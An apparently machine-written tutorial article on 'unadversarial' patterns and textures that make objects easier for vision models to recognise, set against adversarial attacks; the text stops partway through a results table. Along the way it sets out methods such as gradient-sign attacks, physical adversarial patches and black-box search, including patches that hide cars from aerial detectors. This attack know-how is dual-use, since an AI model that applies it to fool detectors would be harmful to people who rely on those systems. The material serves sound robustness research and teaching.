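# Designing Objects That Vision Models Recognise Reliably

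## Image recognition, its failures, and what a designer can change

A vision model is a program that names or locates the objects in a camera image. Such models make more mistakes when fog, blur or an odd viewing angle changes the picture, and engineers usually respond by retraining the model. If they also own the object, they can use the model to compute a sticker or surface pattern that makes the object easier for it to recognise. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) first set out this idea, and was published the following year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. An unadversarial pattern, in that paper's sense, is one that a designer has optimised to lower a model's error on the object that carries it. Other papers use "angelic", "defensive", "assistive" or "amicable" for much the same thing.

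Take a drone that has to find its landing pad in fog. Cameras are the dominant sensor for precise landing where satellite positioning is unavailable, according to *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026), so a bad picture can mean a bad landing. The operator can collect foggy images and retrain the model. The operator can also repaint the pad. Bright yellow is the obvious choice, and Salman and colleagues grant that it might help, but yellow is a guess based on human eyesight, and models tend to rely on different features from the ones people use. Their proposal is to let the model's own errors determine the paint. (Many operators already put a printed code on the pad for separate software to decode, though fog, glare and shadow can hinder that too, as Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, point out.)

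### What a vision model computes

A classifier takes a whole image and returns a score for every category on a fixed list, such as "minibus" or "container ship". The scores usually add up to one. The category with the highest score is the model's answer, and that score is its confidence. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large general-purpose vision model, defines a detector's task as providing a bounding box, a rectangle around one object, for every instance of the listed categories. Each box has its own category and confidence.

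A detector's confidence can differ from its chance of being right. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the average gap between the two for five detectors. The gap stayed below 0.03 for three YOLO models, which are fast detectors that process the image in one pass. It was between 0.20 and 0.28 for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, and reached 0.58 for DETR, which uses the transformer architecture.

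Someone also has to choose how confident a detector must be before a box counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold catches more real objects but also produces more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off for one YOLO detector without changing its weights, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand met the target, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. On night-time driving scenes from another dataset, meeting the same target produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, which would make the detector useless in a car. A pattern that raises the model's confidence in a real object would help the model detect it without lowering the threshold.

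The loss is a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct answer. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct category, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a confidence of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient lists, for each number in the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. During training, engineers compute the gradient with respect to the model's internal numbers, called weights, and adjust them to reduce the loss. They can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. Attacks on vision models and unadversarial patterns both use this method.

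### Distribution shift and corruption

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. For example, a drone may approach its landing pad at an unusual angle, or a factory robot may have a cheap, noisy camera.

Mahin and colleagues trained their five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images, then tested them, with no further training, on real scenes of fog, rain, snow and night. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if its category is right and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Scores were 19 to 35% lower in rain than in clear weather, 16 to 24% lower in snow, 50 to 63% lower at night and at most 3% lower in fog.

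That last figure makes the detectors look better than they are because it averages over four categories. In fog, the score for people fell by 9 to 13%, but the score for buses rose, and the foggy images contained only 23 buses. The bad-weather images also come from a different dataset than the training images, so the change of dataset may account for part of the loss at night or in rain.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten grades of artificial fog to videos of flying drones and found that the detection score fell by 96% between clear sky and the thickest grade. Most of the drop occurred in light to moderate fog. They then trained a second model on both clear and foggy images. It did better at every grade of fog and lost 9.1% of its score in clear sky, but it still collapsed in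 the thickest fog. The artificial fog is cruder than real fog because it is densest at the centre of the frame, where the camera operators had kept the drones, so the size of the drop probably does not carry over to a real airfield. The limit on retraining seems more likely to apply there, since no model can recover an object that has left almost no trace in the pixels.

Another weakness of retraining is that someone has to guess the shift in advance. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. They introduced ImageNet-C, a test of how models cope with corruptions they have not trained on. A corruption here is a degradation that nobody designed to cause errors. The test is built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs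 in 1,000 categories. Software applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity, producing 75 damaged versions of each image.

| Group | Corruptions, and what they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (the graininess of light itself); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion (a fast-moving camera); zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
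| Weather | Snow; frost on the lens or window; fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic stretching of small regions; pixelation; JPEG compression |

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark scales each against an old reference model, AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

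and the mean of the 15 values, as a percentage, is the headline score. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. In 2019 ResNet-50, then a standard classifier and still a common test subject for unadversarial patterns, made errors on 23.9% of clean images and scored 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the gain over AlexNet came almost entirely from better accuracy on clean images; the extra error that corruption caused had hardly shrunk.

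Those scores are now history. The model in *DINOv3* classifies 88.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly and has an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, against 22.7 to 40.0 for the eight other recent models in the same comparison. (The set-up differs from the 2019 one, so it is safer to read these numbers against each other than against ResNet-50's.)

Progress has been uneven, however. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on 49 kinds of image change. All the models had downloadable weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest commercial systems. On the more visual of the two question sets, most mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness,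 which looks far worse to a person, lowered it by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, and the largest drop was 34 points, for one model on images with a resizing artefact. The researchers hypothesise that, because these models split an image into small squares, distortions of local shape disrupt them more than changes in colour or brightness do. Whatever the cause, how bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it, so a designer who picks paint by eye may misjudge how well a model will recognise the object.

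### Adversarial examples

Corruption scores describe average behaviour under damage that takes no account of the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this with the worst case, in which someone tailors a small change to one particular model. The result is an adversarial example. In the notation of Salman and colleagues, the attacker looks for

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

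Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. The change $\delta$ is a list of amounts to add to the pixels, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may use, typically those too small for a person to notice. The attacker chooses the change in $\Delta$ that maximises the loss.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on the effect, left it as a puzzle. How can a network that does well on new images fail on ones that look identical to them? The paper's tentative answer was that the bad images are extremely rare but spread everywhere, much like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to almost every ordinary image. A year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) put the blame on something simpler, namely that networks respond to small input changes in a nearly linear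 way. The paper backed this with an attack that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the model is close to linear, the loss rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so many invisible changes add up to a large increase in the loss. In one of the paper's tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

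An attacker who wants one specific wrong answer replaces $y$ with that answer's label and subtracts the step, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. This reduces the loss for the chosen label. If the chosen label is the correct one, the same method helps the model recognise the image.

A single gradient step is fast but imprecise because the gradient changes as the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues instead took many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to keep the total change within $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this iterative method and reports that it works better than a single step. A similar method, projected gradient descent, is the standard tool today, and a few steps of it are enough to change the predictions of many models.

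All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. Someone standing in front of a camera has to use a physical object instead. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, allowed the change to be visible but confined it to one area. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous sticker that pushes a classifier towards a category the attacker chooses, in any scene and from many positions and angles. When their "toaster" sticker was placed on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the scene beforehand, so anyone could download and print the pattern. Other groups made spectacle frames that defeat face recognition and three-dimensional models whose surface colouring misleads a classifier from many viewpoints.

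### What the designer controls

Salman and colleagues used these methods for the opposite goal, searching for the pattern that minimises the loss. The pattern was either a patch, which is flat and covers part of an object or image, as in the attack, or a texture, which is an image wrapped around the whole surface of a three-dimensional object.

The approach requires that the designer can change the surface of some objects before the camera records them, and knows at that point what each object is. The designer cannot control the weather, the camera's faults or the background, so a pattern has to work across variations in all three. A designer who could set every pixel of the final image would not need the approach, because they could write the correct label into the picture. The designer also needs a model, or a close stand-in such as a simulator, through which to compute gradients.

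The designer has to know an object's class in advance, which is trivial for a landing pad or a machine part. A printed pattern that identifies a crate cannot also show whether the crate is full, because that may change after printing.

Many recognition tasks fail the first condition. Nobody can repaint wild animals or a rock on the road, so any gain in recognising them has to come from better models or better pictures. The model in *DINOv3* identifies species in iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs, with 89.8% accuracy. Sometimes the object's owner does not want it recognised. The detectors that Levy Birkental and colleagues tested are meant to spot intruding drones near airports, and the people flying those drones will not add markings to help. Whether a drone meets the condition therefore depends on who flies it. In road traffic, a bus company could redesign its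 own fleet but not the cars around it. It would have reason to do so, since buses lost more than three quarters of their detection score at night in the tests by Mahin and colleagues.

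## How a pattern is optimised for a fixed model

A bus company that wants a vision model to recognise its buses starts with a trained model, some photographs of buses or a 3D computer model of one, and an area of bodywork to fill with a pattern. The vision model's weights stay fixed while a program adjusts the pattern's colours to reduce the loss. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the program adjusts them all together.

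### The objective

Lowering the loss on a single photograph is easy and nearly useless, because no camera will take exactly that photograph again. The company needs a pattern that lowers the loss on average over the pictures that cameras are likely to take. Write $p$ for the pattern, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its correct label, and $t$ for one way the pattern might appear, such as a particular position, size and angle. If $A(p,x,t)$ is the photograph with the pattern added in that way, the designer looks for

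$$p^* = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L(f_\theta(A(p,x,t)),\, y)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random photographs and random appearances.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so at each step the program draws a few photographs and appearances at random and averages their gradients. Each estimate is noisy, but over thousands of steps the errors tend to cancel. Anish Athalye and colleagues devised this technique, called expectation over transformation, for attacks. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe this origin in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, then use the technique to help classifiers instead. Si, Li and colleagues (2023) give the attacker's formula in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*. It maximises the average logarithm of the probability of a chosen answer. If the chosen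 answer is the correct one, this formula is the same as the one above, since the usual loss is the negative of this logarithm.

The loss can measure something other than classification error. Salman and colleagues optimised the surface of their simulated landing pad to reduce the squared error of a model that estimates the drone's horizontal position relative to the pad. The same method works with any model whose error can be measured and differentiated with respect to the pattern.

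### The patch algorithm

To make a flat patch for one category, Salman and colleagues repeat a short loop:

1. Fill a small square with random colours. (This happens only once.)
2. Draw a batch of labelled training photographs and keep those of the chosen category.
3. Pad the patch with zeros until it is as large as a photograph, and make a mask of the same size, with 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere.
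4. Draw a random rotation, change of size and shift, together called an affine transformation $T$, and apply it to both the patch and the mask.
5. Paste the patch into the photograph.
6. Run the fixed model on the result, compute the loss for the correct label, and trace the gradient back to the patch's pixels.
7. Move every colour value in the patch by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 2.

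If $m$ is the mask, the pasting and the update are

$$x' = x \cdot (1 - T(m)) + T(p) \cdot T(m), \qquad p \leftarrow p - \eta \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_p L(f_\theta(x'),\, y)\right)$$

The first term removes a region of the photograph, and the second fills it with the transformed patch. The update uses the fast gradient sign method but subtracts the step an attacker would add, to reduce the loss. The loop ends when the loss stops falling or after a fixed number of rounds.

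Step 6 works because, when software rotates or shrinks a patch, each pixel it pastes into the photograph is a weighted average of a few nearby patch pixels. The weights depend on the patch's angle, size and position, but not on its colours. So if a pasted pixel takes 70% of its colour from one patch pixel and 30% from the next, 70% of its gradient goes back to the first and 30% to the second. A patch pixel's total gradient is the sum of these contributions, and is zero if the pixel falls outside the frame.

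The random position in step 4 is partly for convenience. Ideally the patch would always sit on the object, but most classification datasets don't record where the object is, so Salman and colleagues place the patch anywhere in the image. During training it will sometimes appear in the sky beside the bus and sometimes cover half the bus. This probably favours patterns that are strong evidence for "bus" by themselves over patterns that bring out the features of a real bus.

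The published description has two oddities that matter for reproducing the method. The pseudocode sets the mask to 1 wherever the padded patch is greater than zero. Taken literally, this makes any colour value at or below zero transparent, so it is safer to store the mask separately as a square of ones. The pseudocode also uses signed steps, while the main text describes ordinary gradient steps, in which pixels with larger gradients move further. Training used batches of 512 images, a step size of 0.1, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. These settings suggest ordinary steps. With signed steps of 0.1, a colour on a scale from 0 to 1 would cross its whole range in ten steps, which seems too coarse for fine adjustment.

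The exact settings seem to matter little. Salman and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and got very similar results. They trained each patch for 30 passes through the data, although the patches had settled within the first ten. Their published example code uses a step size of 0.001 to make a 10 by 10 pixel patch for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, so the patch covers about a tenth of the picture. While making the patches for their main tests, they applied only the routine image variations used in the model's own training, without adding fog, noise or blur.

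### A worked example

As a simple example, suppose a model gives each object a single score $s$ and converts it into a probability for the correct class with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If an object scores −1.0, that probability is 0.27, so the model misclassifies the object.

The designer may colour three pixels on the object. Each starts at 0 and can take any value between −1 and 1. The model is linear, with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 on the three pixels, so

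$$s = -1.0 + 0.8p_1 - 0.5p_2 + 0.3p_3$$

If $P$ is the probability, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to pixel $i$ is $-(1-P)w_i$, where $w_i$ is that pixel's weight. At the start, the three gradients are −0.58, 0.37 and −0.22. A signed step moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, so with a step size of 0.5 the pixels become 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. A second step moves all three to the ends of their range.

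| Patch pixels | Score | Probability of correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 (after one step) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1, −1, 1 (after two steps) | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| −1, 1, −1 (opposite signs, full strength) | −2.6 | 0.07 | 2.67 |

The last row is the attacker's result. It takes the same calculation and the same three pixels, with the signs reversed.

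A third step would change nothing, because every pixel has reached its limit. The patch can add at most the sum of the weights' absolute values to the score, here 1.6, so the designer can do better only with more pixels or with pixels where the weights are larger. An ordinary first gradient step at the same rate would have reached a probability of only 0.34, because it moves each pixel in proportion to a gradient that is below 0.6 everywhere.

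Suppose the object sometimes appears in a different position, where the same three pixels are multiplied by weights of 0.3, 0.8 and −0.5. In that position, the finished pattern of 1, −1 and 1 gives a score of −2.0 and a probability of 0.12, which is worse than having no pattern. Expectation over transformation averages the gradients from both positions before taking the sign. After two steps, the pattern is 1, 1 and −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 in the original position and 0.65 in the new one. Its average probability is 0.46, compared with 0.38 for the pattern optimised only for the original position.

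Despite this gain, the compromise pattern is no better than a blank patch in the original position. A designer therefore has a reason to leave out conditions that will never occur, such as side views of a landing pad that drones only see from above.

Because a real network is not linear, the final pattern can depend on the random start and may not be the best one possible.

### Textures for three-dimensional objects

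To cover a whole object with a pattern, Salman and colleagues start from a mesh, a computer model of the object's shape built from small flat faces. A flat patch pasted into photographs shows little about how paint will look on a curved bonnet or from behind. Their method needs pictures to use as backgrounds, but no photographs of the object itself.

At each step, a program picks a random background and a random position and orientation for the mesh. A renderer, software that computes what a camera would record of a three-dimensional scene, draws the mesh with the current texture and lays it over the background. The fixed classifier processes the composite picture, and the program computes the loss. The optimiser then needs a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if, for example, one spot on the texture became a little redder, but an ordinary renderer outputs only the finished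 picture.

Salman and colleagues get round this with a UV map, which records where on the flat texture each point on the object's surface gets its colour. They render the mesh a second time in the same pose, with a texture in which each point's red value is its row number and its green value is its column number. If a pixel in this second picture has red 40 and green 120, the same pixel in the first picture shows the texture at row 40, column 120. Blank pixels belong to the background.

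With this lookup table the program builds a simplified picture, copying each object pixel straight from the texture and every other pixel from the background. The simplified picture is linear in the texture's colours, so its gradient is easy to compute. Write $x_{rend}$ for the full render and $x_{simple}$ for the simplified picture. The program gives the classifier

$$x' = x_{simple} - \text{detach}(x_{simple}) + x_{rend}$$

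where "detach" marks a copy that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two simplified pictures cancel in value, so the classifier processes the full render. The gradient, however, passes only through the first term. The program then updates the texture with a signed step, as it does for a patch.

The stand-in accounts for where each part of the texture appears in the picture but ignores lighting and warping. Suppose two renders show the same spot on a bus, one in full sun and the other in deep shade, where only a tenth of the spot's colour reaches the camera. The loss gradient at the pixel is 0.2 in the sunny picture and −0.5 in the shaded one. The correct gradient for the spot is 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the optimiser should lower the colour value. The stand-in gives both pictures full weight, which makes the gradient −0.3, so the optimiser raises the value instead.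 Glare can cause the same error, because changing the paint has no effect on a pixel that is already pure white.

These errors affect only the direction of the step. The loss is computed from the full render, so a designer can still tell whether the texture is improving, and with many random poses some of the errors will average out. The textures helped in simulation, so the approximation was good enough there. It would probably do worse on shiny or deeply folded surfaces.

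A differentiable renderer avoids the approximation. It computes the image and the gradient of every pixel with respect to the scene's shape, camera, lights and texture, so a spot in deep shade gets a small gradient. Pestana and colleagues used PyTorch3D. At each step they rendered a batch of views of the object with different cameras and lighting (15 views in the examples they show) and backpropagated the loss from all of them to one texture. In their renders, this gave better patches than optimising on flat photographs. Their pseudocode adds the gradient of the loss to the texture where it should subtract it, so the update as printed would make the object harder to recognise. Pestana and colleagues also list Mitsuba 2, the renderer that Salman and colleagues used, as differentiable, so Salman and colleagues presumably chose the linear approximation for simplicity.

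Pestana and colleagues store a texture either as a flat image with a UV map or as one colour for each corner point of the mesh. The second method needs no map, but a large flat door may have only a few corner points, too few to hold a detailed pattern. In both methods, a mask limits the changes to chosen areas. On a car, they left the windows, lights and tyres unchanged, because a driver couldn't see through a painted windscreen.

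The masks also changed how the textures looked. When the optimiser could repaint the whole car, it produced fairly smooth textures with recognisable parts, including a door handle that the original computer model lacked. When it could not repaint the windows and tyres, the textures were patchy and noisy. Pestana and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that repainting everything removes features the classifier relies on, so the optimiser has to put them back, whereas a masked car still has them.

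Unlike Salman and colleagues, they covered random parts of the training photographs with blank rectangles when making flat patches. This was to prevent overfitting, where a pattern works only on the pictures used to make it. The photographs were 1,000 recent pictures of vehicles from Flickr, and they kept only those that an existing classifier had labelled correctly. This is an easy way to remove mislabelled pictures, but it also removes the hard ones, which a designer would most like the pattern to help with.

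### Patches for detectors

A detector has to find an object as well as name it, so a patch that raises the confidence for "person" but shifts the box onto a nearby lamp post has failed. Si and colleagues therefore minimise a joint loss:

$$J_{det} = J_{loc}(\hat{b}, b) + J_{conf}(\hat{c}, i)$$

Here $b$ is the list of true boxes and $\hat{b}$ the list of predicted boxes matched to them. The location term $J_{loc}$ grows as the predicted boxes differ more from the true ones. The confidence term $J_{conf}$ grows as the confidences $\hat{c}$ in the correct category $i$ fall. The patch pixels receive gradients from both terms.

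Much the same calculation produces a decoy when the location term is dropped and there is no real object under the patch. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) makes decoys to catch cheats in online games who use a detector to aim. The decoys are meant to make the detector report a player where there is none, so the optimiser does not use the position of a true box. It keeps the detector fixed and raises the average confidence of the 100 strongest predictions anywhere in the image. The method discards patches that fail to reach a high enough confidence.

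Si and colleagues use photographs in which people have already marked a box around each object, so the program can place a copy of the patch at the centre of every box of the chosen category. The copy's side is proportional to the box's shorter side, and the copy covers at most a quarter of the box's area. If its side were half the box's shorter side, the patch would cover a quarter of a square box but only a twelfth of the box around a standing person three times as tall as they are wide. The scaling is meant to give the detector information about the object's size, which should help it draw the box. It also means that a printed patch should be sized to its wearer, smaller for a child than for an adult.

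The patch starts at zero, and the program updates it using only the sign of the gradient. Si and colleagues found this more effective than plain gradient steps when the patch changes size from one object to the next. A likely reason is that a patch gets a smaller gradient on a distant person, where it fills fewer pixels, than on a nearby one, and using only the sign removes this difference in scale.

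In crowded scenes, one person's patch may hide part of another's. The program pastes all the copies first and then computes the gradient through the whole arrangement, so only the visible parts of each copy affect the update.

The joint loss, at least in the paper's simplified form, has no term for false alarms elsewhere in the picture. Si and colleagues report that, on average, their patches did not harm the detection of other objects, but they want further checks in realistic scenes, particularly on pedestrians without a patch. A designer worried about this could add photographs of unpatched people to the training set and include their boxes in the loss.

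The designer also has to decide whether to simulate bad weather during training. In the version Si and colleagues call corruption-aware, the program pastes the patch into the picture, adds artificial frost to the whole picture, and then runs the detector. The frost goes on after the patch because real frost on a lens obscures the patch along with everything else. In the corruption-agnostic version, the program trains the patch on clear pictures, and bad weather appears only in testing. On frosted photographs both patches helped, but the one trained with frost helped more.

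However, training with simulated weather does not always help. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) optimised patches to hide cars from a detector in aerial photographs. They expected simulated weather to make the patches more robust, but it did not do so reliably and sometimes hindered them. This is compatible with the earlier result, because they studied an attack and did not match training to one known type of frost. If the designer knows the likely corruption, it makes sense to train with it. Training with a broad mixture of weather may produce a compromise like the one in the worked example.

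### Printing and photographing the pattern

The optimiser can choose any colour a screen can show, and a printer can't reproduce all of them. The optimiser can also give neighbouring pixels completely different colours, and a camera a few metres away will blur these together. Work on physical attacks deals with both problems by adding penalties to the loss. For a designer who wants to help the model, the full objective becomes

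$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L(f_\theta(A(p,x,t)),\, y)\right] + \alpha\,\text{NPS}(p) + \beta\,\text{TV}(p)$$

NPS is the non-printability score. In a common version, someone measures the set $C$ of colours that the printer can actually produce, and the score adds up the distance from each pixel to the nearest of them:

$$\text{NPS}(p) = \sum_{i,j} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_{i,j} - c \rVert$$

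TV is total variation, which measures roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{TV}(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j})^2 + (p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j})^2}$$

A patch in one flat colour has a total variation of zero, and random speckle has a very high one.

With a large enough smoothness penalty, the optimised three-pixel patch loses some performance at close range but still works at a distance. Close up, the striped pattern 1, −1, 1 gives a probability of 0.65. From far enough away, the camera blurs the three pixels into their average, one third, and the probability drops to 0.31, barely above the 0.27 of the blank patch. A plain patch with all three pixels at 1 gives 0.40 at either distance. The striped pattern has a total variation of 4 and the plain one has 0, so the plain patch scores better on the full objective once $\beta$ is above about 0.12.

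Woo and Lee set the weight on printability to 0.01 and the weight on smoothness to 2.5, following earlier work on physical patches. These weights depend on how a program scales each term, so they are at best a starting point. In preliminary trials, smoothness weights of 1.0 and 2.5 both gave patches that looked less unnatural and still worked. Woo and Lee conclude that a moderate smoothness penalty is essential, but they held the printability weight constant and did not study how the two penalties interact. Size also matters. They printed a patch of 200 by 160 pixels at about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to cover a car roof, so each pixel was roughly 5 to 6 millimetres across.

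For a three-dimensional object, the designer can measure roughness on the flat texture or on the rendered image. *RAUCA* (2024), a paper on camouflage that hides vehicles from detectors, applies the roughness penalty to the rendered vehicle, including its light and shadow. This seems more sensible for a pattern meant to look smooth outdoors, though shadows then add some roughness that no choice of paint can remove.

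The objectives that Salman et al., Si et al. and Pestana et al. give for helpful patterns include neither penalty. Salman et al. used a household inkjet printer, with no extra preparation, to print the same patches they had used on digital photographs, and the prints still helped. So the penalties are not strictly necessary at short range. It is not known whether they would have improved the printed patches, but this would be easy to test.

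### Generative models and search without gradients

The methods so far require the designer to compute gradients through the model. A bus company usually can't do this for the software in other people's cars. It might use a similar model as a stand-in, or optimise one patch for several models at once. It might also treat the target model as a black box, using only its outputs to search for a good pattern by trial and error.

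The obvious method is to change one colour value at a time and see whether the confidence rises. For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, testing each of the 7,500 values slightly higher and slightly lower takes 15,000 queries for a single step. Natural evolution strategies are more economical. They change all the pixels at once in random directions, query the model on each altered patch, and average the random changes, giving more weight to those that improved the score:

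$$\nabla_p L \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[L(p + \sigma u_k) - L(p - \sigma u_k)\right] u_k$$

Here each $u_k$ is a random pattern of the same size as the patch, $\sigma$ is the size of the trial change, and $n$ is the number of random patterns. The estimate is rough, but $n$ can be far smaller than 7,500. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses this approach for an attack that needs only the detector's confidence scores. The search can still take many queries. The same paper cites an earlier attack of a different kind that took about 110,000.

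Recent work has used black-box search to find helpful changes, but it edits the image after the camera has taken it. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) compares several gradient-free methods that look for a small adjustment, called a visual prompt, to add to the pixels before they go to a black-box model. These searches have no correct labels, so they reward adjustments that make the model's answers less uncertain, which can make the model more certain of a wrong answer. Someone designing a bus knows the correct label, so they can reward the right answer directly. *Whispering to a Blackbox* (2026) similarly learns a change to images that improves the performance of a fixed text-reading model.

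*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) also edits images to protect them from later attacks, and looks for a way to do so without optimisation. It defines the ideal protective change as the opposite of the average attack over many classifiers. The average of enough fully optimised attacks was related to the Laplacian, a standard filter that picks out edges and fine detail, so ordinary image sharpening partly approximates the ideal change. If this carried over to physical objects, a designer might get part of the benefit by giving a surface crisper edges and stronger contrast.

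The optimiser can also adjust the input to a generative model instead of adjusting pixels directly. A diffusion model produces pictures by removing noise in stages, starting from a list of numbers called a latent code. Adjusting this code keeps the result closer to an ordinary picture. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes several groups that have made attacks on detectors this way, one of them with expectation over transformation. With the loss reversed, the same method might suit a bus company that wants a pattern that helps detectors and also looks like a livery. Nobody seems to have published such a design yet.

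The most closely related methods have other purposes. *Rectified Noise* (2025) describes research on "positive-incentive noise", in which a network learns to generate noise that makes a task easier. It reports that earlier papers used this noise to improve ordinary neural networks and vision-language models, but the noise goes into the computation, not onto an object. *Ninja Codes* (2025) uses a neural network to generate physical patterns, but they are fiducial markers, printed codes that tracking software locates to work out a position.

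## How aiding a model differs from attacking it

A bus company that optimises a livery to make its buses easier to recognise and a vandal who optimises a sticker to hide a bus can run almost the same program. Five differences might separate them: the sign of the gradient step, whether the pattern promotes a true label, who controls the object, whether anyone has to hide the pattern, and whether the model changes. Whether the label is true matters most, though some borderline cases are hard to classify even by that test.

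### Five points of comparison

A designer subtracts the gradient step to lower the loss for the correct label, while an attacker who will accept any error adds it to raise that loss. An attacker who wants a specific error, such as a bus labelled "container ship", also subtracts the step, but computes the loss with that label instead of the correct one.

The designer differs from both kinds of attacker in wanting the model to give the true label, yet some definitions of an attack ignore whether the label is true. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) treats a detector's output on the unaltered picture as the correct answer and counts any change in that output as a success, so the attacker doesn't need to label any pictures. By this rule, a sticker that makes a detector find a bus it had been missing would count as an attack, because it changes the output.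 Conversely, Pestana and colleagues' formal definition of a helpful image requires the label to stay the same while the confidence rises. Taken literally, this excludes any pattern that corrects a mistake.

The designer usually owns the object, while the typical attacker tampers with someone else's sign or supplies a doctored file. But an object's owner can also attack a model. Si and colleagues cite earlier work on wearable patches that stop a detector from finding the wearer, which people could use on their own clothes for privacy. Salman and colleagues warn that unadversarial patterns, which aid a model, could become part of overreaching surveillance. An employer who put such a pattern on every uniform would be aiding the model even if the workers objected.

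Attackers often hide their changes to avoid discovery. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans, gives another reason: an invisible change leaves the picture's content intact, so the original label must still be right. The bus company doesn't need that guarantee, because it already knows the correct label. Pestana and colleagues conclude that helpful changes need not be subtle in most realistic settings. Visibility is still a poor test of intent, because attacks can be conspicuous too, as with the "toaster" sticker that Brown and colleagues designed.

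Neither aiding a model nor attacking it changes the model's weights. Salman and colleagues call this the fixed-model setting and contrast it with a free-model setting, where one organisation trains the model and designs the objects together, as a factory might for its own robots. They studied only the fixed-model setting. Their method would also work for the factory, but designing the model and objects together might work better. Pestana and colleagues distinguish their patterns, which leave the model unchanged, from defences against attack, most of which alter the software and lose some accuracy in normal conditions.

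### Amicable aid

*Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration of the reversed step. Their program altered each image file by taking 100 small signed gradient steps towards the correct label.

The program ran with two limits on the total change. The "weak aid" could change a pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. The "strong aid" had a limit of 10, which had no effect because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The resulting pictures no longer showed their original content. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

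| Images and model | Original | Small changes | Changes that destroy the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.59 | 100 | 77.59 |
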